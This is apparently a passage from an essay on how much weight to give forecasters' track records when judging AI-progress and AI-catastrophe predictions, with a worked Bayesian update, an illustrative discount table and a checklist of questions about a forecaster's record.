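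In both cases, the event that would bring the two closer is unlikely, and the more likely result moves each further from the other. This must happen when someone's beliefs are coherent, because her present estimate is the average of her possible future estimates.

Near-term questions do little to settle the disagreement between the two groups, because most of it concerns what happens later. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes occurring within the next thousand years.

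A crux tests who is right about 2030 and records how each person says she will react to the result. Someone who wants to seem open-minded can, without penalty, promise to change her mind a lot if something happens that she privately considers almost impossible. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opponents write down in advance how strongly each result would count, and let outside reviewers hold them to it. Even then, it is unclear how much being right about 2030 should count for 2100. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-run risk.

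### A worked update

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a forecaster has real skill on the kind of question in her record. If the forecaster passes a calibration test that anyone could pass by hedging, the reader's estimate stays at 20%.

Now suppose she passes a better test, which skilled forecasters pass three times as often as unskilled ones. The odds that she is skilled rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

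That number covers only the first premise. The reader still has to multiply it by the probability of each later premise, given the ones before it. The discounts in this table are invented, and readers should replace them with their own.

| | AGI within ten years | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| She has skill on the questions in her record | 43% | 43% |
| It covers this topic | 60% | 30% |
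| It holds at this horizon | 50% | 20% |
| She is reporting what she believes | 90% | 80% |
| All four | 12% | 2% |

The last row is roughly the weight to give the forecaster's estimate. Suppose she puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 50% and the reader puts it at 20%. If the reader adopts 50% when all four premises hold and keeps 20% otherwise, the reader's new estimate is 0.12 × 50% + 0.88 × 20%, or about 24%.

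Suppose the reader starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe. A forecaster who says 20% moves her to 5.3%, and one who says 0.12% moves her to 4.9%. She would learn more from the forecasters' reasons than from their track records.

A record on closely related questions is worth more. If the forecaster had passed the same test on questions about AI progress, the 60% discount for topic would largely disappear and the weight on her AGI forecast would rise from 12% to about 19%. A harder test would also help, but even if it made the reader certain of her skill on the original questions, the other three discounts would limit the weight to 27% for AGI and about 5% for catastrophe.

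### What to ask about a forecaster's record

A bad answer to an early question makes the later ones matter less.

1. Did someone record all her forecasts before the outcomes were known, including the failures?
2. Could a person who knew only the test have done as well?
3. Which baseline did she beat, and on how many unrelated questions?
4. How many of those questions were about the same topic as the new forecast?
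5. How far ahead did they look?
6. If the event is rare, how many similar events have had a chance to happen?
7. What does she gain today by giving a high number or a low one?
8. What does she expect to see in the next few years, and how far would each result change her mind?
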